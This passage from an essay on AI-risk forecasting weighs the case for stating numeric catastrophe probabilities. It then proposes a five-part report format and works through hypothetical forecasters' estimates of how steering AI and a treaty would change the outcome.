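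The main defence of stated probabilities comes from Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, in an earlier interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger points out that people who debate AI policy, for example in congressional hearings, already assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say how big they think it is. Published forecasts give them something to disagree with. A politician who says the experts are far too worried then has to explain why. Karger compares these forecasts to the surveys that have tracked economists' predictions of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

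Stated probabilities also make it harder for people to forget what they predicted. Recht's own example supports Karger here. According to Recht, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. We know Ehrlich was wrong because his prediction had a date. If he had written only that hunger was a grave concern, his supporters could still defend the claim.

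The comparison with inflation works less well for extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct forecast. Harford accepts that forecasts of smaller disasters, such as those on the AIRO dashboard, avoid this problem and may be informative about larger disasters. Without scores, a forecaster has to meet only a weak standard. As Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, the theory of subjective probability requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another, but not to match the world. A, B and C all meet that standard.

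A rough number is still useful for telling apart someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance and someone who gives it 50%, because they will probably disagree about almost every policy. It is much less useful for comparing people who give similar numbers. Karger concedes to the critics that policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from a group of strangers, and easier to rely on analysts who explain the important mechanisms. Both sides could therefore accept a number with an explanation short enough for people to repeat.

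### A compact way to report a view

A forecaster can give most of the missing information in five parts. The table shows what A might write, taking 2100 as the deadline.

| Part | A's report |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | 60% that AI goes fine up to 2100 |
| Main routes | 60% that people steer AI effectively, and then 90% that it goes fine. 40% that they don't, and then 15% |
| Valuation | "Fine" means that people live well and humans still make the decisions that matter. Comfort under permanent AI control doesn't count |
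| Spread across people | B and C also say 60%. If steering works, the three of us say 90%, 60% and 40%. If it fails, we say 15%, 60% and 65% |
| What would change the estimate | If the major powers sign an AI treaty and keep to it, 79%. If steering clearly fails, 15% |

One participant in the discussion of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* would ask "What would change your p(doom)?" instead of asking for p(doom), and the last part answers that question. A reader can also check the parts against each other, since the probabilities of the routes have to add up to the total.

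A should add a sentence about cause and effect if anyone might use the report to decide what to fund. For example, A might write that steering causes about half of the 75-point gap between the routes, and that the rest reflects how easy AI turns out to be. The foundation's programme would then add about 3.75 points to A's forecast instead of 7.5.

C's report would have the same first line as A's, but its second line would give a fine outcome only a 40% chance if people steer effectively, because C fears concentrated power. Someone at the foundation who read both reports could ask C what would make steering safer. Suppose C answers that a treaty no single government or company can control would raise that 40% to 70%. With the treaty, C's overall forecast would rise from 60% to 66%. Raising P(S) by ten points would then add half a point to C's forecast instead of subtracting 2.5, so A and C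 could both vote for the programme for compatible reasons.
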